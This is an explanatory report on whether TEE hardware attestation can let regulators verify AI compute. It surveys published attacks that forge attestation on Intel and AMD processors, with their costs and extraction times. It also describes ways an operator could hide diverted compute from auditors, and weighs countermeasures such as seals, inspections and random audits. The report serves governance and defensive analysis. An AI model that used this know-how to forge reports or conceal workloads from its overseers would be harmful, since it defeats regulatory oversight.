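| Attack | Products affected | Access and equipment cost | Forged attestation | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors | Physical access, or in some cases privileged software access; under $10 | Yes | AMD released new firmware |
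| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; about $50 | Reported for AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Yes | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Yes for Intel, which also undermined checks on NVIDIA GPUs | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

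The BadRAM team said it could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine that SEV protects, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD nevertheless rates the flaw as medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*.

KU Leuven, the university where part of the Battering RAM team works, says the attack costs less than 50 euros. The evidence that it defeats attestation is weaker. It comes from a forum post about a Dark Reading article, *A $50 'Battering RAM' Can Bust Confidential Computing*, which says that the attack breaks SEV's attestation feature.

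The WireTap researchers told SecurityWeek that they had extracted an attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that this took under 45 minutes and that Intel's verification library accepted forged reports. The researchers also used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network's system.

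Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the work to newer processors and to TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 and say hobbyists could do the same. They then ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting another computer's report as their own. In the earlier example of servers A and B, the processor's signature was meant to prevent this. An operator who can forge that signature can defeat the protection without attacking the GPU's own key.

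Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. They do not report forging AMD's attestation.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that needs no physical access and extracts the secret seed behind the VCEK signing key on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors.

### Why the manufacturers call these attacks out of scope

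Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the Battering RAM researchers among others, says AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

Hardware manufacturers expect the data centre to provide physical security. This is defensible for cloud computing, because a customer can choose a provider that protects its machines well. A regulator who accepted the same arrangement would be relying on the operator not to tamper with the evidence in its own custody.

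The manufacturers also can't easily fix the cause. When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to this design and says that fixing it requires changing the processor's hardware. Intel's older SGX processors for PCs didn't have this weakness, but according to Chuang and colleagues, those processors supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, whereas the server design supports 1 TB. An AI model may need hundreds of gigabytes, so going back to the old design isn't practical.

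### Firmware updates and revoked keys

Firmware updates help against BadRAM. AMD's new firmware checks the memory when the server starts and sets a field called ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE in the attestation report. A verifier can reject any report where that field is 0. But Battering RAM passes such checks because it behaves normally during start-up, according to The Hacker News (2025). For TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that it can't update the memory encryption of existing processors.

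An update normally replaces the VCEK, but an owner who has extracted AMD's seed could presumably derive the keys for any patched version too. The owner could then sign reports that show up-to-date firmware, whatever the server was really running.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but an operator who steals a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone. The verifier could look for signs of misuse, such as reports from two hundred servers signed with one processor's key. It could also reject every vulnerable processor model, but TEE.fail affects every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon, so this would also exclude honest operators.

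A register of approved processors makes cheating take more work. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers and wants to hide what 100 of them do. If the regulator accepts any genuine Intel processor, one stolen key can sign reports for all 100. If the regulator accepts only registered processors, and each may sign for only one server, the operator needs 100 keys. At 45 minutes per key, the time reported for WireTap, stealing them would take 75 hours, or about two weeks for one technician. That might deter a small company, but it wouldn't deter an operator with a billion-dollar data centre.

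### Inspected sites

Chuang and colleagues recommend confirming that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Some blockchain projects have begun to do this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) likewise aims to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation endorses the machines it takes responsibility for.

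The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. If the operator rents its servers from a cloud provider, the provider's guards control access to the hardware, so the operator can't cheat without the provider's help. If the operator owns the building, its own endorsement adds nothing, and the regulator needs staff on site, either its own or an independent body's.

In his study of hardware for AI governance, Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable because it needs no new technology, but he notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Quarterly inspections leave about 90 days between visits, and the WireTap researchers needed less than an hour to extract a key. Occasional visits may still reveal traces of an attack or an undeclared server room, but to prevent key theft, someone independent has to control access to the machine at all times.

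Remote location checks cost less. A trusted server sends a chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that whatever signed it is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check can detect smuggled chips, but it doesn't show who can open the machine. An operator who has copied the signing key could also use the copy to reply from the declared site while the chip runs elsewhere.

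### Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to resist every attack. For companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, it should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on detecting violations at nuclear sites.

He assumes that companies would mostly attack software and that only groups with more resources could realistically mount physical attacks. That assumption is too optimistic for today's servers, because hobbyists can carry out one such attack for under $1,000. He also points out that even a state can't take apart and alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument against a plan that requires altering every chip, but it doesn't apply where one stolen key can sign for many machines.

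Inspectors could put seals on ordinary servers so that nobody can reach the memory without leaving a mark. They would have to do so before the operator receives the servers, because a key stolen before the sealing would still work afterwards. When a memory module fails, an inspector would have to attend the repair or recheck the server afterwards, which could happen regularly in a data centre with thousands of servers.

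A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may be less secure and a high standard of physical protection could take several years to reach.

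Of these replies, seals applied before delivery and continuous independent control of the site protect best against an owner with time and money, though both depend on people as well as chips.

### Computing power that no report mentions

Even with perfect hardware, a report covers only the virtual machine that produced it. Gloria Z points out that the server's host software could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The first would still produce valid reports because the two are isolated from each other.

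She says a regulator must check that the operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation can help with the first two, but she finds no settled way to show that the declarations are complete.

A small gap is enough to matter. Take her example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of this capacity, the hidden work amounts to

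10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

If an operator diverted 1% of its computing capacity, and that share ran at 10¹⁷ operations per second, it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take a little over three years, or about 116 days if the operator diverted 10%.

Regulators can look for hidden work using evidence that doesn't come from the chips' signing keys. Power meters and network monitors show how busy a data centre is. An auditor can also require a GPU to complete a calculation with the declared model's weights, under a deadline it can meet only if the weights are already in its memory. To cheat, an operator has to keep all this evidence consistent with its false declarations.

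These methods would probably expose a large diversion, but nobody has shown that they can detect a diversion of 1%. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. He also reports that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, and he found no published error rates for detecting training from power use. A data centre's power use could easily vary by more than 1% for innocent reasons.

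The auditor can also rerun randomly chosen tasks from the operator's declarations. If 1% of the declared tasks are inventions that cover up hidden work, a check of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The operator could instead declare only real tasks and overstate the computing time of each by 1%. To catch that, the auditor would have to time the rerun to within 1% on equivalent hardware. Random checks therefore work well against invented tasks but less well against small exaggerations.

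### Readiness ratings for training and inference

Ansari published two surveys of governance mechanisms in 2026, one in April on hardware for controlling training and one in September on inference. Each rates twenty mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D) or speculative. The ones most relevant to attestation are:

| Mechanism | Survey | Rating | Main reason |
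|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Training | Currently deployable | Needs people, not new technology |
| Remote attestation linked to a licence that an authority renews | Training | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against a determined owner | Designers of today's hardware had cloud customers in mind |
| TEE attestation of a training run | Training | Requires R&D | Training uses too many GPUs, and TEEs leak information |
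| Counting operations on the chip | Training | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| TEE attestation of inference | Inference | Near-term | The technology exists, but model providers don't offer it |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Inference | Requires R&D | Only research systems exist |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Inference | Requires R&D | Far too slow for large models |

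TEE attestation gets a better rating for inference than for training, mainly because inference is a smaller task. One server can often answer a request, whereas a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs. The April survey also reports that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together on one task. That reason is weaker now because NVIDIA's speed tests used a server with several protected GPUs, but a server is still far smaller than a training cluster.

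The ratings also measure availability more than resistance to cheating. In the September survey, Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology already in commercial use. He then tests each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer. TEE attestation of inference is adequate against two of the twelve, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one. The other three don't apply. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

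One researcher assigned these ratings. For the September survey, a second rater repeated seven of them, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. This reasonably supports the general order, but seven ratings are too few to settle individual cases.

According to the April survey, TEE attestation is a strong fit for regulation within one country, where an authority can also demand documents, question staff and impose penalties. For a treaty, the survey relies more on physical inspection, chips that count operations, and proofs of how a developer trained a model. The chips and proofs still require R&D, so a treaty signed soon would have to depend mostly on inspectors.

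### Laws that rely on companies' own figures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

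According to Ansari, all three approaches rely on self-reported compute figures, and none has established an independent technical way to check them. These compute rules therefore give hardware attestation no defined role. The thresholds also do not cover inference, as he notes in his September survey, so they offer no basis for checking which model an operator runs from day to day.

A company could still offer attestation as supporting evidence, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where the AI Act leaves the choice of technology open. It should first agree with the authority on which verifier, reference values and hardware the authority will accept. Otherwise it may pay for protected servers and then have to supply the same information on paper.

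Ansari advises lawmakers to fund research on mechanisms that don't yet work before requiring them, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. By that standard, a law could reasonably require attestation from a rented server in a guarded data centre as one piece of evidence among several, but it would be premature for a law to treat a report from a machine in the operator's own building as proof.

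### Dependence on a few chip makers

Even if nobody has opened a server, trusting its attestation means trusting the company that certified its signing key, which could also certify a false one. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. A chip maker could certify a false key secretly, or its government could force it to. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a report that combines their signatures wouldn't reassure a country that suspects American pressure.

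One answer she discusses is for reports to require keys from several independent parties, so that no single company could forge a report. Another is for chips to use physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations instead of a key that the maker installs, though Ansari says this technique needs more research on its security and feasibility. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders look for flaws and backdoors, but Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing remains hard to inspect, so buyers can't easily confirm that a chip matches the published design.

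The small number of manufacturers also helps regulators. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced chip production, so governments could introduce a new security feature by reaching agreement with only a few companies. Ansari expects this opportunity to fade between 2032 and 2036 as other countries build factories and developers learn to spread training over many sites. He estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Work that began in 2026 would then finish in 2032 at the earliest, which may already be too late.

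Countries that import chips also object that some proposals would let a foreign authority switch off their chips remotely. One answer is to require the consent of a majority of governments before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The objection is weaker against attestation alone, because a chip that only reports on itself keeps working whatever the verifier decides. But the importing country still has to trust the maker's certificates, and the maker's home government can still cut off supplies of new chips.
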